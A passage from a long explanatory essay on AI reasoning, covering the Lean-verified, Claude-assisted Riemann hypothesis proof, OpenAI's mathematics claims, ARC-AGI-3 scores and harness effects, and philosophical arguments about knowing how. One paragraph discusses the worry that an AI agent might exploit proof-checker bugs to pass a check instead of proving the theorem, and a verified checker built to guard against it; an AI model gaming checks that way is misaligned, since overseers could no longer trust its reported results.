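This uncertainty doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, because Lean checks the proof itself. A small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry that one computer is checking another's work. It points out that Claude works statistically, whereas a proof checker applies its rules literally, and that programmers have written separate versions of the kernel in different languages.

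A Lean check can still mislead people in two main ways. The code might prove an easier statement that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis, or a bug in the checker might let a false step through. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, addresses both. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The statement certifies that:

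- Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people had found.
- The code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several different checkers accept the proof.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's version of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument.

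A more realistic concern was that an AI agent might exploit a bug in a proof checker instead of writing the proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that some people began to worry about this after powerful AI models exposed a spate of such bugs during 2026. He hadn't seen an agent try it without being asked to, but he built a checker called con-leche that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof. The communities used it, along with another checker of the same kind.

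Their certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends it to a larger family of functions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked a version of this for Dirichlet L-functions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). He confirmed that all 175,187 modules of code compile and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Even broader versions remain open, though Alpöge expects the method to work for one of them.

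It is usually hard to establish whether an AI system's steps support its conclusion, but the answer is unusually firm in this case. Very few human proofs have been checked so thoroughly.

### Correct, but not yet understood

Mathematicians know that the proof is right but not why it works. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts can't follow Alpöge's outline, and that one of them called the Lean code the only reason to take it seriously. Terence Tao, who had suggested in October that the hypothesis might be settled around 2050, compared the proof to strip-mining and said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

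Others are more hopeful. James Maynard of Oxford thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has already circulated a draft explaining the methods.

Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author doesn't fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari disagrees in his blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026). He argues that Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof couldn't exist unless its author understood it, and that this is no longer the case. He at first compared Alpöge to somebody who takes the right book off the shelf of an infinite library, then accepted a reader's criticism that this made Alpöge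 sound too passive. He concludes that he doesn't know how to judge the achievement.

On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, finds it credible, while Calegari has doubts and says he could be wrong. Masullo said it wasn't fit for submission, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, which quotes the New York Times.

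The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis and for each of six other "Millennium" problems. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and says that reaching a rigorous human understanding will be hard, but it announces no prize. The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. When the BBC asked whether an AI-assisted proof could win, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, replied, "We haven't decided", according to *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026).

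The institute's caution is mostly about understanding and credit. If reasoning means reaching a conclusion by valid steps, the proof already counts. If it also requires being able to explain the idea to someone else, Claude hasn't yet shown that it can explain this one, and Alpöge says he can't explain all of it either.

### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes claim and 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's results involved much less visible human steering. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Millennium problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set a powerful model to work on several mathematical problems, using millions of dollars of computing. About a week later, it announced that its agents had shown a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. The official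 problem allows such a force, so a correct proof would count as a solution.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results the same day, and a dispute over credit followed. The Clay Institute has referred to "claims" that the problem is settled and is watching how mathematicians' understanding develops.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model behind its Navier-Stokes claim. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI acknowledged that the rest might contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The evidence is therefore stronger for some manuscripts than for others.

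The release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie. In *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, an Economist article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says he never expected to see even this in his lifetime, and he calls the full Riemann proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

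| Result | Human part | State of checking | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 68 Erdős problems | Epoch AI chose the problems and the budget | Epoch AI counts both as solved | Results for mathematicians under the same limits |
| Navier-Stokes | OpenAI chose the problem and paid for the computing | Mathematicians are studying the claims | The Clay Institute's acceptance |
| 722 manuscripts | Largely undisclosed | Lean proofs for many, none for others | The number of failed attempts |
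| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge steered the work | Lean and Mathlib communities certify it | The prompts, the computing used and a readable proof |

### Old ideas in new proofs

A model can't have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed, but it could have memorised the parts. Researchers who studied OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof found many familiar ideas in it. Keating thinks people had toyed with these ideas but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. His first impression of Alpöge and Claude's proof is that it is completely different, though nobody understands the argument yet.

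Some mathematicians say that AI models use people's work without giving credit. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), Álvaro Lozano-Robledo complained that others had to reverse-engineer examples found by Claude to learn that the examples used work by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun. Another post by theHigherGeometer quotes a mathematician who believes that a draft accidentally shared online in January 2025 was later used to train AI models. He offers no direct evidence, and only the AI companies could easily check.

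These complaints matter for credit, but they are weaker as objections to the claim that models reason. Human mathematicians also build almost everything from other people's results, and remembering those results isn't enough to know which ones to combine or in what order. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture about distances between points. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers observed that it had used highly non-trivial human mathematics, but he thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

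The simple form of the recall objection therefore fails for these proofs. A more careful version, that models recombine known techniques and never invent new ones, could still be true. Mathematicians can test this version on the Riemann proof once they can read the proof.

### How far the results reach beyond mathematics

Lean's help is easy to underestimate. Suppose a model writes each line of a formal proof correctly 99.9% of the time. Without checking, it would have about one chance in 22,000 of getting 10,000 lines right, and almost no chance of getting 17 million right. A checker that flags each faulty line lets the system rewrite that line and continue. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence about a system that includes Claude, a proof checker and a gifted mathematician, and Claude alone, answering a question once, might do far worse.

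In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude, asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, had instead proved a smaller result about the zeros. The company's records of that run list many abandoned approaches. The successful one came from a sub-agent, a copy of the model working on one part of the problem. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, a transcript of its work, shows that the sub-agent wrote out the argument and then ranked the ways the argument could be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new". The agent coordinating the project also expected an error. Two Anthropic mathematicians then examined the result, and a Lean version of the proof passed the standard check.

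This is some of the better evidence on how such a system works, because it includes dead ends and self-criticism along with the final answer. But it comes from Anthropic, and a written transcript may not fully reflect the computation that produced it.

These successes could be cherry-picked. A company that tries a thousand problems and publishes only the ten it solves will look brilliant, and the 722 manuscripts don't show how many attempts failed. Cherry-picking is less of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis because people had named it as a milestone long before. In 2024, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was using it as an example of a shocking future result, and a week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035. Random attempts also would not produce a valid proof of that length, however many were made, so something in the system must have been very good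 at choosing what to try.

Claude's part is harder to separate from Alpöge's. He had wanted to solve the problem since childhood, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz likened the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Calegari suspects that the success reflects both skill with AI and access to better models and more computing. An experiment could help separate these factors by giving the same model and budget to ten number theorists and ten good mathematicians from other fields, and having the model work on the same open problems by itself. If the model did equally well in all three conditions, human guidance would matter little.

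So far, the proof shows that a mathematician working with an AI system can outreason every mathematician who worked on this problem without one. It doesn't show how the AI alone compares with the best mathematician alone. FrontierMath, which uses problems with known answers, comes closer to showing what a model can do by itself, but nobody has published scores for a comparable group of mathematicians under the same conditions.

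Most reasoning outside mathematics can't be verified by a proof checker like Lean. A doctor has to decide which facts matter and how far to trust each one, working from incomplete information in which the patient may have left out the most important symptom. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified the early sign of failing breathing but then explained it away, and a proof checker couldn't have caught that mistake. Skill at mathematics probably helps with such problems, since both require keeping track of many facts and their consequences. How much it helps is an empirical question that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't settle.

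## Learning an unfamiliar task

A system that proves theorems has trained on a great deal of mathematics, so its proofs don't show how well it would handle a task unlike anything in its training. People face unfamiliar tasks whenever they start a new job or learn a new board game.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge and the amount of experience it needed. Skill alone isn't enough to show intelligence under this definition, because a system can also become skilled through a vast amount of practice or because a programmer built in the solution.

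Suppose two systems each win 60 of 100 games against the same opponent at a new board game, System A after 50 practice games and System B after five million. If both started with the same knowledge, A is more intelligent on Chollet's definition because it needed only a hundred-thousandth of the practice. A's result would be much less impressive if its developer had given it a strategy from a nearly identical game. Learning speed matters most when something changes. If one rule changed, a fast learner might recover within a few games, while a slow one might need another million.

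Prior knowledge is hard to measure because nobody can list everything a person or model already knows. Chollet's tests therefore use puzzles that require only knowledge nearly everyone has. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the latest of these tests, describes this knowledge as basic ideas about objects, shapes and physics, and the idea that some things pursue goals.

### How AI overtook ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

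Chollet published the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds to solve one. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 made the first real progress.

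ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that AI has overtaken people on this version too. It cites a score of 52.9% for GPT-5.2, at $1.90 per puzzle.

ARC Prize suspects that practice explains part of this progress. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful ones. Few puzzles are then really new to the model. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the correct colour codes for ARC puzzles, but the instructions had used only numbers and hadn't mentioned ARC. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, though it doesn't show that the model had memorised any answers.

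### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games, which ARC Prize calls environments. Anyone can play 25 of them, and ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. A model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but don't include the rules or what winning involves.

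A player therefore has to experiment. Someone who opens tu93, a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, might press a key and see one shape move. She has to work out that she controls this shape, how the patrols behave and where she should go. Once she has a theory of the rules, she can plan a route, but she has to revise the theory if the next move surprises her. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what she learned in earlier ones.

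The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also ran programs that pressed keys at random, and aimed to exclude levels that such a program would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They came for 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game, were prompted to finish after about 20 minutes, and had to stop at 30. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

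The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on that rule. It doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All 10 players who tried the game r11l completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35. The results add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%.

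ARC Prize also chose the games partly because they are hard for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A low AI score on such a test shows a real weakness, but not that people are better at learning unfamiliar tasks in general, because somebody could also collect tasks that machines learn quickly and people don't.

### How the score compares actions

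For each level that a system completes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took, and *h* is the median number among the people who completed that level. If *h* is 18 and a system takes 24 actions, it scores (18/24)², or about 56%, on that level. If it takes 36, twice as many as *h*, it scores 25%. A level that it doesn't complete scores zero.

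The squaring penalises systems that find a solution by trying everything. The cap of 1.15 limits how much a system can gain from finding an unusually short solution. (As printed, the formula would allow 1.15², or 132%, on one level, but the text gives the limit as 115%.) Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first, and a system that completes only the first three can't score more than 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

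Forum user momom2 objects that these rules almost guarantee humans a high score. The objection is fair with regard to human scores, because people who failed a level don't affect its baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records of the public games that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but 48% is plausible because people completed only 42% of those games.

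The scoring rules alone don't explain the very low scores of early 2026. A system that completed every level but took five times as many actions as people would still have scored 4%, and no model came close to that.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| Between March and July | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
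| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Not stated | 100% |

The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and both September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The newest score warrants more caution because TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) doesn't name the harness, though it reports that ARC Prize confirmed the score.

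TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Astra probably outperformed the average human tester even on the standard harness. It scored 62.7%, above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for people, even though it played private games that ARC Prize describes as significantly harder than the public ones.

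### What the two harnesses remember

Everything a model has learned about a game has to be in its context, which makes the harness unusually important in this test.

With the standard harness, a model writes a reply that contains its next action and any notes for later use. The reply stays in the context, but OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. As a result, the context showed the model's earlier moves but often not the reasons for them, and eventually the first moves were missing too.

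The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI uses both features in its own products. In July, the two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it generated to a sixth.

The effect on Astra was even larger. With its reasoning setting off, it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, while its best score on the standard harness was 62.7%. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

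On the standard harness, Astra scored higher with reasoning off (35.2%) than with a low amount of reasoning (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which this harness keeps, but ARC Prize hasn't tested this.

### Does the harness belong to the system?

ARC Prize had good evidence for its decision in March to exclude specially built harnesses from its official scores. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness's builders had seen a few of the games, so a high score could partly reflect their ingenuity. Nvidia later built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 completed every level, according to TNW.

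This objection is much weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no strategy for the games and would help with any long conversation. Human players remember why they made their last move, so taking that memory away from a model adds a difficulty that people didn't face. The Provider Adapter therefore gives the fairer comparison with humans, and it is closer to Burnell and colleagues' advice to test the whole system.

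The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. ARC Prize gave that reason in response to OpenAI's July results, according to The Decoder. The harness also tests whether a model can write notes good enough to continue from. Astra recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact shorthand, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, but it now publishes both scores.

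### Did developers prepare for the games?

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% took about six months. ARC Prize had already published the format and 25 examples, so a developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize warned about this in March, but its report on Astra doesn't address whether OpenAI trained Astra this way.

Memorised solutions can't explain the score, because the private games differ from the public ones. Practice with similar games could still help a lot. A player who has tried a thousand of them will quickly guess that she controls one shape and that touching another might end the level. Applying these habits to a new game is real learning, but Chollet's definition counts the earlier practice as experience, so a score achieved with that practice would be evidence of less intelligence than the same score without it.

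There is some evidence that the ability isn't limited to ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the model could have read a great deal about the original.

A better check would be to test a finished model on a new kind of interactive task before its developer could train it on anything similar. People with no experience of the format would take the same test.

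### What counting actions leaves out

On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

But only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. The people had a time limit, and their $5 bonus depended on completing the game rather than on using few moves. Pressing a key to see what happened was a sensible way for them to learn, since it took a second and didn't reduce their bonus. Some of Astra's advantage may therefore come from thinking longer before each move rather than from learning better from what it sees.

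Computing for the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, averaged over the 55 games in the private set used for these scores. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Since people fail many games, the cost per completed game would be higher, perhaps $35 at the 42% success rate on the public set, which would make Astra roughly ten times as expensive. ARC Prize also estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game, but it isn't fair to compare that with a commercial price for computing, which also covers expenses such as hardware and staff.

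The score doesn't account for prior training either. Using simple shapes limits the knowledge a game requires, but players can still draw on whatever they already know. Astra has trained on far more text than anyone could read, while an adult has decades of experience handling objects and a brain shaped by evolution. Nobody knows how to measure both on one scale. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how much experience a system needs inside a new game, which is only one part of Chollet's definition.

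Learning from fewer examples is still useful. In a laboratory, each experiment may take a week and use up expensive materials, while a few extra hours of computing are cheap. A system that needed half as many experiments as a chemist would be valuable there even if it used far more computing than the chemist's brain.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this general intelligence

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. In its report, ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". These statements are compatible, since claiming parity on one set of games is much weaker than claiming that a system can learn any skill a human can.

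ARC Prize replaces each test once AI systems master it. This could look like moving the goalposts, but ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. Its reasons are sound. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Someone learning to manage a restaurant can't count on any of this. The games also don't test whether a player still has the skill a month later.

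According to TecStudio, early users complained that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score, interrupted long tasks to ask strange questions and sometimes repeated the same steps in a loop. These complaints are anecdotal, but nothing in ARC-AGI-3 would rule out such problems.

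## Knowing an answer and being able to use it

Someone who has worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game can explain them to a friend and still play badly. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that explaining and playing depend on different kinds of knowledge. He distinguished knowing that something is true, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing how to do something, such as play the piano. He rejected the view that knowing how is just a matter of knowing more facts, which he called the "intellectualist legend".

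### Ryle's regress

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives several reconstructions of Ryle's best-known argument. The simplest has four premises:

1. Anyone who does something uses her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something is knowing some fact.
3. To use a fact, she must first think about it.
4. Thinking about a fact is also doing something.

Suppose a cook makes an omelette. The first two premises imply that she uses a fact about omelettes, and the third implies that she has to think about that fact first. But thinking about it is also something she does, so she needs another fact about how to do that, and has to think about that one first. These steps never end, so she could never start cooking. Since people do make omelettes, Ryle rejected the second premise.

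The other premises are easier to give up, though. The first holds only for intentional actions, since a clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips doesn't. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red, but she needn't set out to think about it. If thinking about a fact can happen unintentionally, the regress stops there. The third premise looks doubtful because people turn a doorknob on their way out without thinking about doorknobs.

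A later version of the argument is harder to dismiss. A person who knows many facts can apply the right one or the wrong one to a problem, and choosing well seems to be a skill even when the choice isn't deliberate. If that skill were only knowledge of another fact, she would need skill to use that fact too. Ryle's opponents answer that a good choice of fact can be evidence of knowledge even if no further knowledge guided the choice.

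Ryle also borrowed a story from Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion, but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion. He accepts this but still can't see that the conclusion follows, and more facts of the same kind won't help. Ryle concluded that people show their knowledge of a rule in "performances which conform to the rule, not in theoretical citations of it". The models that barely improved at the Tower of Hanoi when researchers gave them the solution method look rather like this student.

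### Stanley and Williamson's reply

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. Roughly, according to their definition as quoted in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of this fact "under a practical mode of presentation".

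Part of their case comes from grammar. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same form as "Hannah knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and the second sentence means that she knows a fact. Critics reply that other languages work differently. Russian, for example, has a verb for knowing how to do something that never takes a that-clause.

The practical part of the definition is meant to explain how someone can know a true answer and still be unable to use it. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim." The beginner believes this, and it is true, but he would still drown. Stanley and Williamson can say that he doesn't yet know the fact in the practical way. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this doesn't solve the problem, and others object that the word "practical" covertly reintroduces knowing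 how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* also argues that we can still ask whether someone thinks of the fact in the correct way, which restarts the regress.

The philosopher Carlotta Pavese makes the idea more concrete by comparing practical thinking to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest steps that a particular system can execute. A recipe would then be practical knowledge only for a cook who can carry out every step. This definition is much clearer, but it makes ability part of the knowledge, so much of Ryle's point still holds.

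### Describing a procedure and failing at it

Suppose an AI system correctly explains how to move a patient's records to a new database, then deletes half of them while trying to do it. On Ryle's view, it doesn't know how to move records, even though it explained the steps correctly.

On Stanley and Williamson's view, the system may either know the facts about moving records without knowing them practically, like the beginner at the pool, or know how to move them but be unable to do it. Early defenders of this view said that a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play. A system without permission to write to the new database would be in her position, but one that had permission and chose the wrong command would not.

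The two views therefore differ mostly in what they call such cases. On either view, a tester can't infer from a correct description that the system can do the job. The tester has to remove any outside obstacle and watch the system try. A model that fails a large Tower of Hanoi only because the solution is too long to write out is like the pianist.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. That definition is a strong form of the idea that we should judge intelligence by performance alone instead of relying on descriptions. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

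Block imagines a machine that takes part in typed conversations lasting an hour. People can type only a finite number of conversations in that time, so a huge team of programmers lists every one in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it repeats this process until the hour ends.

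The argument's two premises are that this machine is possible in principle and that it isn't intelligent. If both are true, being able to give sensible replies isn't enough for intelligence, and how a system produces its replies matters too. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he can play chess.

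This shows that behaviour is never conclusive by itself, but it still has some value as evidence.

### Could anyone build the table?

The obvious objection is that such a table would be too large to exist. Block starts from an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

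Block answers that he is refuting a definition, so the machine only needs to be logically possible. He seems right. He also suggests ways to shrink the table, such as storing shared openings once or limiting the vocabulary to 850 words, but admits that these only postpone the explosion in its size. Some AI researchers would add to the definition that the system must avoid such an explosion. Block points out that this concedes his conclusion, because it judges intelligence partly by what happens inside the system.

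But the reply works well against a different claim, that today's language models are just lookup tables. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model can hold 2 × 10¹² bits. A table with only one entry for each of Block's 10¹⁵ sensible sentences would have 500 times as many entries as the model has bits. A model can't have stored replies to most of the things people might write to it, so it must work many of them out somehow.

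A program could seem intelligent by using unintelligent tricks. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning stock questions, and it fooled people in short conversations. Long and varied tests are much better at exposing such tricks.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Exams for people usually sample only a few questions, on the assumption that somebody who answers those correctly understands the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that assumption holds for AI. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterwards acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme.

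"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible example valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a few questions will expose it. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that no person with a wrong interpretation would answer entirely correctly. If a model answers the whole keystone correctly but still has a wrong interpretation, the researchers call its understanding "potemkin", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

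As the keystone, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The next table shows how often they then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 27.5% |
| Generate | Construct a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
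| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 40% |

(For classification, the paper reports a "potemkin rate" of 0.55, which is double the share of wrong answers, so that a model guessing at random would score 1.)

The researchers also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time overall, with rates of 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. But training for reasoning didn't reliably help with the main tasks. In editing, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an error rate of 52%, compared with 36% for the related model DeepSeek-V3.

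The results are good evidence that, for these models, defining a concept correctly was a poor predictor of using it correctly. The evidence that people are different is much weaker, because the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. They relied on their own judgment that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. That seems right for the rhyme, but many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet and couldn't write a line of iambic pentameter. Economics students often recite a definition and then misapply it.

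Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a definition alone may be too weak a test of understanding, and they simulated stricter tests that also required several correct classifications. Performance on further questions improved only modestly. Some of the literary failures may also occur because models process text as tokens, which don't directly represent sounds or syllables. All seven models are at least a generation old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the systems of late 2026.

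### Computing the best choice and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied decisions instead of concepts. They told a model it was in a room with coloured buttons, each giving random rewards with its own average, and asked it to collect as much reward as possible in 50 presses. This is hard because pressing the best button found so far gives up the chance to find a better one.

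A well-known rule called UCB (upper confidence bound) handles this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In a common version, a button's score is

average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number for that button. Suppose that after 20 presses, red has averaged 0.5 over 15 presses and blue 0.3 over 5. Red scores 0.5 + 0.63 = 1.13 and blue scores 0.3 + 1.09 = 1.39, so the rule chooses blue. An untried button has an infinite bonus, so the rule tries everything at least once.

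Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet even when they did, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64%, but the conclusion is the same.)

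With ten buttons, the model tried only about six or seven, and it mostly stopped trying new ones after ten presses. When the researchers had it press every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the UCB rule. A harness could easily enforce that, so a system could be competent at this task even if the model alone is not.

Training the smallest Gemma model with rewards for its results also helped. Its average score at noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game. This fits Ryle's claim that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated".

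Schmied and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models and compared them with algorithms, not people. They expected larger models to behave similarly, but GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer systems explore much better, at least in games.

### Medical advice that doesn't reach the patient

Somebody has to act on a system's advice, so a correct answer can be wasted even if the system never contradicts itself. The randomised study by Bean and colleagues shows where that happens. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

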